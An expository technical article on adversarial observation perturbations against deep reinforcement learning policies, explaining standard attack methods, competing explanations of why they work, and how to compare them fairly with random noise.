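# Adversarial perturbations of reinforcement learning policies: telling structured signal from random noise

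## Policies, observation perturbations and three explanations of why they work

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error how to act in an environment that gives it rewards. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the agent's actions. A change to a neural network's input that a person would not notice can completely change its output. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported such altered inputs, called adversarial examples, for image classifiers in 2013. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) found the same weakness in agents that play Atari video games.

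An observation perturbation changes the input an agent receives but not the environment it acts in. It is adversarial when someone chooses it by optimisation to change the agent's action or lower its score. Many experiments show that adversarial perturbations work, but they often don't show why, which anyone who wants to repair the agent needs to know. One possible explanation is that the agent cannot cope with any disturbance of that size, so random noise would have hurt it as badly. A second is that the perturbation exploits an accident of one trained network, so another network trained the same way from a different random start would be unaffected. A third is that the perturbation reverses a pattern that does help the agent choose good actions. In that case, most networks trained on the task will share the weakness, and training it away may reduce performance.

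### An agent that plays Pong

In the video game Pong, for example, two paddles bat a ball back and forth, a miss gives the other side a point, and the first side to reach 21 wins. The agent gets a reward of +1 for each point it wins and −1 for each point it loses. In Huang and colleagues' set-up, the network's input is the last four frames, since a single frame would not show which way the ball is moving. Each frame is converted to greyscale, shrunk to 84 × 84 pixels and rescaled so that black is 0 and white is 1, which gives 28,224 numbers in total. The output is a weighting over the possible actions, such as moving the paddle up or down.

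The function from input to action is the policy, written π(a | s): the probability of action a given input s. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the return as the sum of rewards over an episode, with later rewards counting for less:

G = Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Here R is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Training typically uses this discounted sum, but experimenters usually report the undiscounted total, which in Pong ranges from −21 to +21. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. A deep Q-network, or DQN, learns to estimate Q for every action and takes the action with the highest estimate.

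The state and the observation are different. In Pong, for example, the state is the set of positions and velocities inside the simulator, while the observation is the stack of pixels that the policy receives. Papers on attacks mostly write s for both, which is harmless unless someone alters the pixels, since that changes the observation but not the state.

### Changing the observation and nothing else

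Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) formalized this situation as a state-adversarial Markov decision process in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. At each step of an ordinary Markov decision process, the environment is in state s, the policy picks an action from π(a | s), and the environment gives a reward and moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). The state-adversarial version adds a function ν that changes the state the policy observes. The policy then picks its action from π(a | ν(s)), but the environment still moves on from the true s. For example, if ν shows the policy a Pong ball in the wrong place, the real ball stays on its course, and the agent loses the point if its paddle isn't there to meet it.

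Without limits ν could replace the screen with anything, so each state s comes with a set B(s) of inputs that the adversary may substitute for it. For a fixed policy, the value under the worst possible adversary then satisfies a recursive equation:

Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ Ṽ(s′) ]

The altered input ŝ appears only inside the policy, while transitions and rewards depend on the true state s. Because of the term Ṽ(s′), the best perturbation may be one that doesn't reduce the agent's immediate reward but leads it into a bad state later.

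Zhang and colleagues also showed that the drop in value is at most a constant times the largest change that any allowed perturbation makes to the policy's action probabilities. The constant is 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest single reward, which is about 19,800 for γ = 0.99 and rewards of size 1. Discounted values in such a game can differ by at most 200, so the bound is informative only when the probabilities barely change. A DQN puts all its probability on one action, so a single flipped action in any state makes the bound uninformative. The bound is a good reason to train smooth policies, but it can't be used to calculate how much return a flipped action loses.

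*Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (Korkmaz, 2021) points out that a perturbation that changes the agent's action does not necessarily hurt the agent. Unlike a classifier's test image, a Pong frame has no label for the correct action, and while the ball travels towards the opponent, moving up and moving down may be equally good. The paper defines harm through the score because the score is the only objective measure. A direction in input space is a high-sensitivity direction if a small shift of the observations along it greatly lowers the expected return, while an equally long shift in a random direction leaves the return about the same.

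Measuring a perturbation's harm by the drop in return is slower than counting wrong labels, because a lost point shows up many frames after the action that caused it. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that perturbations also compound along a trajectory, since one wrong move changes the frames that the agent sees next. The experimenter therefore has to run whole episodes. Huang and colleagues averaged ten episodes for each result, and Zhang and colleagues averaged fifty.

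### Norms and budgets

A norm measures how large a perturbation δ is. The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, the l2 norm is the Euclidean length, and the l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. The budget ε caps one of these norms, normally at each time step separately. None of them matches human perception exactly, as Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledge in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, though they still use them.

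The choice of norm determines what kind of perturbation an attack can produce. To compare norms fairly, Huang and colleagues limited each attack to the size, measured in its own norm, of a perturbation that changes all d input values by ε. The limit is then ε under l∞, ε√d under l2 and εd under l1. With d = 28,224 and ε = 0.001, an l∞ attacker can shift every pixel by about a quarter of a grey level. An l1 attacker can make changes that total about 28, enough to turn 28 pixels from black to white without changing the rest.

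In their Pong example under the l1 limit, the best perturbation added a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed the ball. The agent also missed under the l∞ limit, where the altered frame was identical to the original once converted to an ordinary 8-bit image. Across the four games they tested, l∞ perturbations with ε = 0.001 in many cases cut the score by half or more. An attacker needs access to the network's numerical input to make changes that small, because a normal image file would round them away.

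### How to compute a perturbation

Most attack algorithms come from image classification and need a correct label, which reinforcement learning doesn't provide. Huang and colleagues assume that a trained policy plays well, so they treat its top action as the correct one and look for an input that makes this action less likely. A DQN always takes the action with the highest Q-value, so tiny changes to the input usually don't change its choice, and the gradient is zero. Huang and colleagues therefore convert the Q-values into probabilities when computing the attack, but let the DQN play as usual.

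The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

J is the training loss for a network with parameters θ, input x and label y. Its gradient ∇ₓJ measures how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel. FGSM moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. This maximises a linear approximation of the loss over perturbations with l∞ norm at most ε, and it takes one gradient computation.

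Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step at a smaller size α, and after each step an operation Π moves the result back inside the budget:

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₖ, y)) )

PGD searches for the highest loss within the perturbation budget, without assuming that the loss is linear. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses were nearly equal, but the end points were about as far apart as random points in the same region would be. This is a reason for caution in interpreting any single perturbation, because many different ones can raise the loss equally well.

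PGD severely degrades agents' performance. A DQN that Zhang and colleagues trained to play Pong scored a perfect 21 on clean frames, but −21 under ten steps of PGD with a budget of 1/255, a single grey level. FGSM and PGD are old methods, but *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* still treats attacks like them as the natural choice for an attacker who can read the network's weights.

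Carlini and Wagner turned the problem round. Their method (C&W) looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

For a policy, f can be the score of the original top action minus the highest score among the other actions, with a floor at zero, so f reaches zero as soon as another action ties with the original. The constant c sets the trade-off between keeping the perturbation small and changing the action, and the method searches for the smallest c that still succeeds. Korkmaz explains that the method finds the distance to the policy's nearest decision boundary, the surface in input space where the chosen action switches. The perturbation's size is an output of the method, so the experimenter has to rescale the perturbation to a common length before comparing it with noise or with another attack.

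Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, added an l1 penalty, which gives the elastic-net variant:

minimise c · f(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²

With β = 0, this reduces to C&W. With β above zero, each iteration resets any pixel to its original value if its change is no larger than β, and shrinks larger changes by β, so the final perturbation changes fewer pixels. This makes it easier to inspect, but the sparsity comes from the penalty and is little evidence of what the network has learned.

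Policies for simulated robots output continuous quantities such as joint forces, so an attack cannot work by raising one discrete action's score above another's. The maximal action difference attack of Zhang and colleagues instead maximises the divergence between the action distributions π(· | s) and π(· | ŝ). They tested it on an agent controlling Hopper, a one-legged robot, and the return fell from 3,168 to 1,505. With the same perturbation budget, an attack guided by the value estimates from the agent's training lowered the return only to 1,799, while one that trained its own, more stable estimate of Q lowered it to 779. A weak attack can therefore make a fragile policy look robust, or make a chosen perturbation look no more harmful than random noise.

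All of these methods craft the perturbation for each time step separately. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, call such attacks myopic: they push the agent off its best action now, where a planning attacker might lead it step by step into a trap. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, trained the attacker itself by reinforcement learning. It receives the state, outputs a perturbation within the budget and earns −r whenever the agent earns r. Its objective is therefore the return:

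minimise over ν: E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ], with aₜ drawn from π(a | ν(sₜ))

This learned attacker needs no access to the policy's gradients. On two simulated walking robots, it made the agent move in the opposite direction and receive a large negative return, whereas an earlier strong attack had left the agent with a small positive return.

But learning to output a whole image at every step is hard, so Sun and colleagues split the work in a method called PA-AD. A learned "director" chooses how to shift the action probabilities, of which an Atari game has at most 18, and a separate "actor" computes the pixels that produce the shift. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) counts both learned attackers as the adaptive branch of the line of work that Huang and colleagues began.

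### Three explanations

Suppose a perturbation has ruined the Pong agent's score. The least interesting explanation is that it acts like noise, so any disturbance of that size would also have ruined the score, and the optimiser's choice of direction added nothing.

Another possibility is that the perturbation exploits a weakness specific to one network's weights. Training can leave irregularities in a network's decision boundary that correspond to nothing in the game. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) calls inputs that exploit these irregularities "adversarial bugs".

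The third explanation goes back to Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. On their view the perturbation alters a predictive feature, a pattern that helps to get the answer right and that the network had every reason to learn. They define it for a two-way classification task with inputs x and labels y = ±1. A feature is any function f from inputs to real numbers, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if it agrees with the label on average:

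E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if it still agrees after the worst allowed perturbation, where Δ(x) is the set of allowed ones:

E[ min over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition with ρ clearly above zero but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0, so an adversary can make it misleading.

An invented example shows how both can hold at once. Let y = +1 when the paddle should go down and y = −1 when it should go up, with each occurring half of the time. Suppose a graphics quirk makes the odd pixels in one row brighter than the even pixels by 0.002 when y = +1 and darker by 0.002 when y = −1. Let f be the odd-minus-even difference, rescaled to ±1. Then y · f(x) always equals 1, so f predicts the right action perfectly. But an attacker with an l∞ budget of 0.002 can push the odd and even pixels in opposite directions by that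 amount, which flips the sign of the difference and makes y · f drop to −1. The position of the ball also predicts the right action, but changes of 0.002 per pixel are too small to move a bright ball across a dark screen.

A feature is robust or non-robust only relative to a stated set of perturbations, so changing the attacker's budget can change how the feature is classified. For example, under an l1 limit that allows a few pixels to be fully altered, the attacker can draw a second ball, and the ball's position may stop being a robust feature.

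Real data contain many useful non-robust features. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) used a procedure from Ilyas and colleagues to train networks on medical images altered so that only the non-robust features matched the labels. On ordinary tissue images, the resulting network reached a balanced accuracy of 59%, compared with 11% for guessing and 89% for a network free to use all features.

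The definition is harder to apply to a policy than to a classifier, because a policy has no given label to use as y. The trained policy's own action can be used, but then "useful" means only "agrees with what the policy already does". The best action would be a better choice, but experimenters rarely know it. Korkmaz hypothesises that the game environments themselves contain non-robust features, which policies learn as classifiers do. Evidence for this has to come from the policies' returns.

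Nor do the explanations exclude one another. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples that use no non-robust feature, and Crawford and colleagues expect most real cases to lie on a spectrum between bug and feature. (A further account, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), points to superposition, the packing of more features into a network than it has separate directions for.)

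### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Matched noise on the same policy | The same perturbation on other networks | Removing the suspected pattern from clean frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts like noise | Lowers return about as much | Harms them about as much as noise does | Makes no particular difference |
| Network-specific weakness | Lowers return far less | Has little effect beyond that of noise | Leaves normal play intact |
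| Predictive feature | Lowers return far less | Harms networks that learned the same feature | Changes actions, and may lower return |

The noise comparison can rule out the first explanation, but it can't distinguish between the other two because their entries in that column are the same. Testing whether perturbations transfer between models distinguishes them better. Ilyas and colleagues argue that independently trained models are likely to learn similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that alters such a feature should work on all of them. Crawford and colleagues base a measure on this idea, using an ensemble of networks that differ only in their random start.

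The argument is weaker in reinforcement learning. Crawford and colleagues warn that their assumption may fail where performance varies a lot between training runs, as it is known to do in deep reinforcement learning. A policy also gathers its own training data, so its random start affects which situations it meets. As Huang and colleagues remark, two good Pong policies may therefore extract quite different features from the screen. A perturbation that fails to transfer between them could still have altered a genuine feature that the second policy never learned. Successful transfer is ambiguous too, because two networks of the same design may share a quirk of that design.

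Intervention is the most direct test of whether a policy relies on a pattern, but it can miss that reliance. If the policy has a second source for the same information, removing the pattern would reduce its performance only a little.

Zhang and colleagues (2021) describe an agent on a small grid that chooses its actions from a lookup table instead of a neural network. By reporting a neighbouring cell in place of the true one, an adversary can repeatedly send the agent into a trap. This failure can't be an accident of network training. The altered feature is the agent's own position, which is as predictive as a feature can be, so smoothing a network could not help, but a policy that also used past observations could. Zhang and colleagues call this an intrinsic weakness of the policy, and suspect that in Atari games the main problem is the network.

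### Structured, meaningful to the policy, meaningful to a person

A perturbation is structured if it has a pattern, such as neighbouring pixels changing together or changes clustering around the paddle. It is meaningful to the policy if the policy uses that pattern to choose actions, and meaningful to a person if they can look at it and say what it depicts.

An FGSM perturbation can look structured even if the network's filters have learned nothing about Pong. FGSM uses the signs of the network's gradient, and a convolutional network slides the same small filters over the whole image, which can produce regular textures in that gradient.

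A pattern can also strongly affect a model's output even when it looks meaningless to a person. Goodfellow and colleagues showed this with logistic regression, which used a weighted sum of pixels to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The worst l∞ perturbation for this model follows exactly from the signs of its weights, so it targets what the model uses. Shifting pixels by a quarter of the brightness range in this pattern raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%, yet a person would not readily connect the pattern with 3s and 7s.

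The fake ball in Pong is the opposite extreme. A person recognises it at once, and a policy that moves the paddle toward it is presumably using whatever it uses to follow the real ball. This explanation still needs testing, because the blob would look like a ball to a person even if the policy had reacted only to the brightness of that patch of screen.

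## Why a chosen direction beats random noise in high dimensions

In a policy with thousands of inputs, a well-chosen perturbation usually does far more damage than random noise of the same size. Much of this advantage comes from geometry, and it appears even in a function with random weights. Before interpreting a measured gap between the two kinds of perturbation, an experimenter needs to know how large a gap the number of inputs would produce on its own.

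### The shift in a linear score

The simplest case is a score that is a weighted sum of the inputs, g(x) = w · x. If a policy picks the action with the higher of two linear scores, w can be the difference between the two actions' weights, so the action flips when g changes sign. A perturbation δ shifts the score by w · δ, whatever the input x.

Suppose the budget limits the Euclidean length of δ to ε. The best perturbation points along w and shifts the score by ε‖w‖₂. A random direction lies mostly at right angles to w, and its average shift is zero. Its typical shift follows from symmetry. The squared components of a unit vector in d dimensions add up to 1, so each averages 1/d, and so does the squared component along w. The typical (root-mean-square) shift is therefore ε‖w‖₂/√d, which gives

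best shift / typical random shift = √d

The weights have cancelled out, so the ratio depends only on the number of inputs.

Under an l∞ budget, the best perturbation is ε · sign(w), the same rule as in FGSM. Every input then pushes the score the same way, for a total of ε‖w‖₁. Noise that uses the full budget adds +ε or −ε to each input at random. Most of these pushes cancel, and the typical shift is ε‖w‖₂:

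best shift / typical random shift = ‖w‖₁ / ‖w‖₂

This ratio is 1 if only one weight is nonzero and √d if all weights have the same magnitude. For weights drawn from a Gaussian with mean zero, it is about √(2d/π), or 80% of √d.

| Input to the policy | d | Ratio under l2 | Ratio under l∞, Gaussian weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper state | 11 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| One 42 × 42 Pong frame | 1,764 | 42 | 34 |
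| Four 84 × 84 frames | 28,224 | 168 | 134 |

If an l∞ attack with ε = 0.001 is just large enough to flip such a score on the stack of four frames, random signs would need about 0.134 per pixel, or 34 grey levels, to produce a typical shift of the same size. The ratio also depends on the kind of noise. Noise drawn uniformly between −ε and +ε has the same maximum as random signs, but its typical shift is √3 times smaller, so the ratio for the 42 × 42 frame rises from 34 to 58 for the same policy.

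Goodfellow and colleagues saw a practical effect of this near-orthogonality in networks trained to read handwritten digits. An ordinary network misread 89.4% of FGSM images. Training on images with random ±ε noise lowered that error rate only to 86.2%, while training on FGSM images lowered it to 17.9%.

### Why the gap is small for a robot's state

With 11 inputs, about one random direction in twenty achieves at least half the best possible shift, so noise drawn afresh at each of 1,000 steps would do so about 50 times. Under the l∞ budget there are only 2,048 sign patterns, so an experimenter could try them all. With 28,224 inputs, a random direction would have to produce a shift 84 times the typical size to reach half the best, which is practically impossible.

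A ratio of 3 on Hopper is therefore about as unremarkable as a ratio of 150 on Atari frames. The difference between them mostly reflects the sizes of the inputs rather than how "adversarial" each policy's weakness is.

### Random weights show the same gap

The derivation doesn't assume that w comes from training. If w is filled with random numbers, the best perturbation still beats noise by a factor of 134 on the frame stack under the l∞ budget, even though the score has nothing to do with Pong. So beating noise proves that a function is sensitive to a direction, but not that the direction carries a meaningful feature.

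The same is true of some neural networks. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) proves that one step along the gradient, about 1/√d as long as the input, where d is the number of inputs, is enough to change the sign of a random network's output. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the result to networks with any fixed number of layers, as long as no layer is too narrow. They showed that such networks are nearly linear around a given input. For 28,224 inputs, 1/√d is 0.6%, though the theorem multiplies this by a constant that grows quickly with depth. The result does not hold for very deep random networks, because their output is almost the same for every input. An untrained network is therefore a natural control for experiments on trained ones.

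Training doesn't necessarily remove the effect. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, in many standard architectures, the l1 norm of the gradient at the start of training grows as √d. It also suggests that trained networks may return to similar gradients on inputs outside the training set.

A partly correct model is a more realistic case. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, compared a learned linear classifier, with weights ŵ, to the true one that determines the labels. A perturbation at right angles to the true weights leaves the true score unchanged, so it alters nothing relevant to the answer. It can still flip the learned classifier whenever

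ε‖ŵ⊥‖₂ ≥ |ŵ · x|

where ŵ⊥ is the part of ŵ at right angles to the true weights. For dense random errors in the weights and suitably scaled Gaussian inputs, Vilucchio and colleagues show that such a perturbation becomes almost certain to exist as d grows, unless the two sets of weights align perfectly.

If the learned weights ŵ and the true weights have a cosine similarity of 0.9, then ŵ⊥, the part of ŵ orthogonal to the true weights, has 44% of the length of ŵ. With 28,224 inputs, a perturbation along ŵ⊥ alone still shifts the score 73 times as much as typical noise, even though it exploits only the model's mistakes. Comparing a perturbation with noise therefore can't show whether it exploits a network-specific weakness or a predictive feature.

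### Korkmaz's linear policy

Korkmaz carries the argument from a score to a return. The policy is linear: each action a has a weight vector w_a, and in state s the agent takes the action with the largest w_a · s. The proposition states that the weight vector of one harmful action, b, is a high-sensitivity direction. It needs several assumptions:

- There is a set of states that accounts for a significant fraction of the total reward. In these states the best action earns 1, and action b earns 0 in a significant fraction of them.
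- In these states the best action's score leads every other score by more than c and less than D, where c and D are positive constants.
- The weight vectors don't overlap too much: the dot product of any two is less than α times the squared length of the shorter one, with α < 1.
- No weight vector is more than β times as long as another.

The proof adds εw_b to every state, with ε = 2D / ((1 − α)‖w_b‖²). This raises b's score relative to any other action's by at least ε(1 − α)‖w_b‖² = 2D. No other action's score exceeded b's by more than D, so the agent now takes b in all of these states and loses the reward wherever b earns nothing.

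A random vector of the same length is nearly at right angles to every w_a. It changes the best action's lead by an amount of order D/√n, where n is the number of inputs. As n grows, this change falls far below c, and the chance that the noise changes the action shrinks exponentially.

For example, suppose the weight vectors have equal length and are at right angles to one another, D = 1, and the best action leads b by 0.25. The noise typically changes this lead by 2√2/√n. With 28,224 inputs, that is 0.017, far too little to put b ahead. With 11 inputs, it is 0.85, and noise would put b ahead more than a third of the time. The proposition therefore explains the gap on Atari frames but guarantees little for a small robot state.

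The argument also leaves the size of the perturbation open. Korkmaz's definition requires only that some ε works, and the perturbation in the proof has length 2D / ((1 − α)‖w_b‖), which is small only if the weights are large compared with the gaps between scores. Because a linear policy uses the same weights in every state, one direction works in all the states covered by the assumptions. A deep network's gradient changes from state to state, so experiments are needed to determine whether it has such a shared direction. Korkmaz considers it plausible that the argument carries over if a deep policy has only a few high-sensitivity directions, since random noise would rarely point along any of them.

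### How well trained networks fit the linear picture

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that the √d rule also holds, up to constants, for nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundaries are flat enough. They also studied an attacker who can only combine m randomly chosen directions. This attacker needs a perturbation √(d/m) times the size of the smallest possible one, which is only ten times the size when m is 1% of d.

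For the frame stack, 282 random directions amount to 1% of the input dimensions. Picking the best single direction would shift the output about three times as much as a typical random one, while combining all 282 optimally would shift it about 17 times as much. Optimising over a few hundred random patterns therefore comes close to an attack, whereas trying hundreds of noise samples and keeping the worst does not.

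Fawzi and colleagues tested the formula on four image networks, with m between 1% and 100% of d. The average measured distances were within 10% of the predictions. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extends the theory to other kinds of random noise, and its predictions were again accurate for image networks.

The relationship can also be run in the other direction, from errors under noise to the distance of the nearest adversarial example. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ per pixel and a classifier that errs on a fraction μ of the noisy copies of an image. If the classifier is linear, its nearest error lies at distance

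−σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the distance is 0.23 whatever the dimension. The noise itself has length σ√d, which is 0.17 in three dimensions but 5.54 for a small colour image with 3,072 values. For the Atari frame stack it would be 16.8, or 72 times as far as the nearest error.

Ford and colleagues found that most test images lay close to this prediction, for networks trained on two standard image datasets. For one ImageNet picture, 0.1% of noisy copies were classified as "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula predicted that the nearest poodle error was at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. An attack that could target any class found a different error at only 0.024, so a noise test can miss the closest boundary. The adversarially trained network deviated most from the formula, and its errors were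 farther away than predicted.

For a policy, an "error" could mean any action other than the one chosen on the clean frame. An experimenter could then measure how often random noise changes the action, use that rate to predict the distance to the nearest input that changes it, and check whether an attack finds one much closer. If the predicted and measured distances agree, the attack can be explained without an unusual decision boundary, though the boundary could still reflect either a useful feature or a training accident.

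A more general result does not assume a linear model. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ causes errors at rate μ, then at least half of the noisy inputs lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, whatever the shape of the error region. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) points out that this kind of geometric argument explains why adversarial examples are common, but not why a single gradient step finds them so easily. One explanation for that is that the networks are nearly linear.

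Later work supports the effect of dimension but not a purely geometric explanation. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, trained 192 networks on the same pictures at widths from 64 to 400 pixels. Attacks became easier as the resolution rose. For one adversarially trained network, the mean squared change per pixel needed to fool 90% of images fell about 30-fold, while the number of pixels rose 39-fold. The perturbation's Euclidean length therefore barely changed, much as a linear model would suggest. Yet the pictures in each class occupied such a small part of the input space that a leading theorem on the inevitability of adversarial examples gave no useful bound. The study leaves open whether the data's geometry or the networks' design is responsible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey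 of deep learning theory, also concludes that high-dimensional geometry probably isn't a sufficient explanation.

### Where the linear picture fails

Curved boundaries break the √d rule because noise travels far enough for the curvature to matter. If the nearest boundary is at distance r, noise reaches a flat boundary only after about √d · r, and over that distance a boundary with radius of curvature R bends by roughly d · r²/(2R). The bend is negligible only if R is much larger than d · r/2, and the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues requires R to be at least 5d · r for a single random direction. For the frame stack, that minimum is over 141,000 times r. If the boundary curves around the input, noise reaches it sooner and the gap between noise and the chosen direction narrows; if it curves away, the gap widens.

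*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) offers more direct evidence against linearity. A ReLU network is made of many linear pieces, and the paper found that the FGSM direction crosses more of them than a random direction does. It concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation of adversarial examples. That conclusion is too strong if the slope changes only slightly from piece to piece, because the proof by Bartlett and colleagues allows many crossings as long as the gradient stays roughly the same overall. The count does show that the gradient at the starting point may not predict well how the network behaves further along.

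Clipping pixel values to between 0 and 1 changes the noise, because a black pixel can only become brighter. If the whole frame were black, random signs would brighten half the pixels and leave the rest unchanged. The l∞ ratio on the frame stack would then fall from 134 to about 95 for Gaussian weights, and from 168 to 2 for a score that adds up the brightness of all pixels. Noise can also be biased toward brightening without clipping. In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, Kos and Song (2017) found FGSM orders of magnitude more effective than noise on Pong. They drew their noise from between 0 and a positive maximum, which brightens every frame on average.

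The ratio also describes a shift in a score, and the loss of return isn't proportional to that shift. Below a certain budget neither perturbation changes an action, and with a large enough budget both may reduce the agent to the minimum return. The difference in return is greatest at budgets between these two extremes.

Finally, errors accumulate over an episode. In *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Young and Pugeault (2024) changed only the starting torso angle of a simulated walker, by 0.0005 degrees. After 50 steps the runs had diverged significantly, and their total rewards varied widely. The experiment changed the true state, but a single altered observation can have the same effect by changing one action.

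Young and Pugeault measured such divergence with the Lyapunov exponent λ, where a small difference changes over time in proportion to e^(λt). The exponent was positive for all three training algorithms they tested on the walker and on a running robot called Cheetah. On simpler tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, it was negative for two of the algorithms, so small disturbances died out.

Where λ is positive, a better direction gives the attacker only a head start. If λ were 0.1 per step, a disturbance that began 168 times smaller would reach the same size about 51 steps later. This divergence can make random noise more harmful than the one-step ratio suggests, although it need not cause failure, since a walker can take a different path and still walk well. When small effects simply add up, the attacker's advantage can instead grow by another factor of ten over 100 pushes, because 100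 pushes in the same direction have 100 times the effect of one, while 100 independent random pushes typically have only 10 times the effect.

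## Running the comparison with random noise

Geometry gives reason to expect some gap between the effects of an adversarial perturbation and random noise. To measure it, an experimenter runs the same trained policy on clean, noisy and adversarially perturbed observations, then compares the returns. The result depends heavily on how the experimenter generates the noise. The noise in a column headed "Random" can differ several-fold in size from one paper to another.

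### Matching the size of the noise

The experimenter starts by fixing a norm and a budget, then makes noise of the same size as the attack in that norm. With the Euclidean norm this is easy. Korkmaz draws a vector g of independent Gaussian numbers and rescales it to the length of the perturbation v:

r = (‖v‖₂ / ‖g‖₂) · g

An l∞ budget leaves more room for error, because two kinds of noise with the same largest change can have very different Euclidean lengths. FGSM normally changes every pixel by exactly ε, so the closest match is noise that adds +ε or −ε to each pixel at random. Some experimenters instead draw each change uniformly between −ε and ε, as in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026). This uniform noise has 58% of the length of an FGSM perturbation. Gaussian noise scaled so that its largest change equals ε has about a quarter of the FGSM length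 in a stack of four 84 × 84 frames, because the largest of the 28,224 changes is typically about four times the root-mean-square change.

Attacks don't always use their whole perturbation budget, ε. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) tested universal perturbations, which are fixed patterns that the attacker adds in every state. These were smaller than FGSM perturbations with the same ε, because the algorithm adds only as much as is needed to change the action. It is therefore safer to match the random noise to the measured size of the perturbation than to ε. Randomly flipping the sign of each pixel's change gives noise that matches the perturbation in every norm.

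Clipping can undo the match. Pixel values have to stay between 0 and 1, and cutting off whatever falls outside shortens the perturbation. Rauber and Bethge (2020), in *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling*, show how to find the scale η that gives the right length after clipping:

‖clip(x + ηδ) − x‖₂ = ε

Each pixel contributes (ηδᵢ)² to the squared length until it reaches 0 or 1, and then its contribution stays constant. The squared length is therefore a piecewise linear function of η². The algorithm sorts the pixels by the η at which they reach 0 or 1, adds up the contributions in that order and stops where the total equals ε².

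On an all-black frame, for example, zero-mean noise keeps about 71% of its length after clipping, so the experimenter has to multiply η by 1.41. Under an l∞ budget the experimenter can't compensate this way, because the surviving changes would exceed ε. But FGSM also loses every change that would darken a black pixel, so clipping both perturbations and reporting their lengths is usually good enough.

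Another reason to clip both the attack and the random noise is that clipping leaves a faint negative of the image in the perturbation, because a pixel at full brightness can only get darker. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) demonstrates this effect with a photograph of a lemon. If only the attack is clipped, the noise will lack this trace of the image.

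### New noise at every frame, or the same noise throughout

FGSM and PGD compute a new perturbation at every time step, so the random noise used for comparison should also be redrawn at every time step. An attack that adds one fixed pattern should be compared with fixed noise.

Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared an FGSM attack with random noise in the driving simulator TORCS. They averaged the policy's gradients over the first 10 or 60 frames, computed one FGSM pattern from the average and added it to all later frames, with an l∞ budget of 0.05. The clean agent collected a reward of 571.4 in 500 frames. With the FGSM pattern, it collected 8.6 in the 10-frame setting and 22.6 in the 60-frame setting. With random noise, it collected 581.7 and 604.2 in the same settings, and doubling the budget hardly changed these noise scores.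 Pan and colleagues give no spread for these numbers, so the small gain over clean play may be chance, but the gap between noise and attack is far too large to be.

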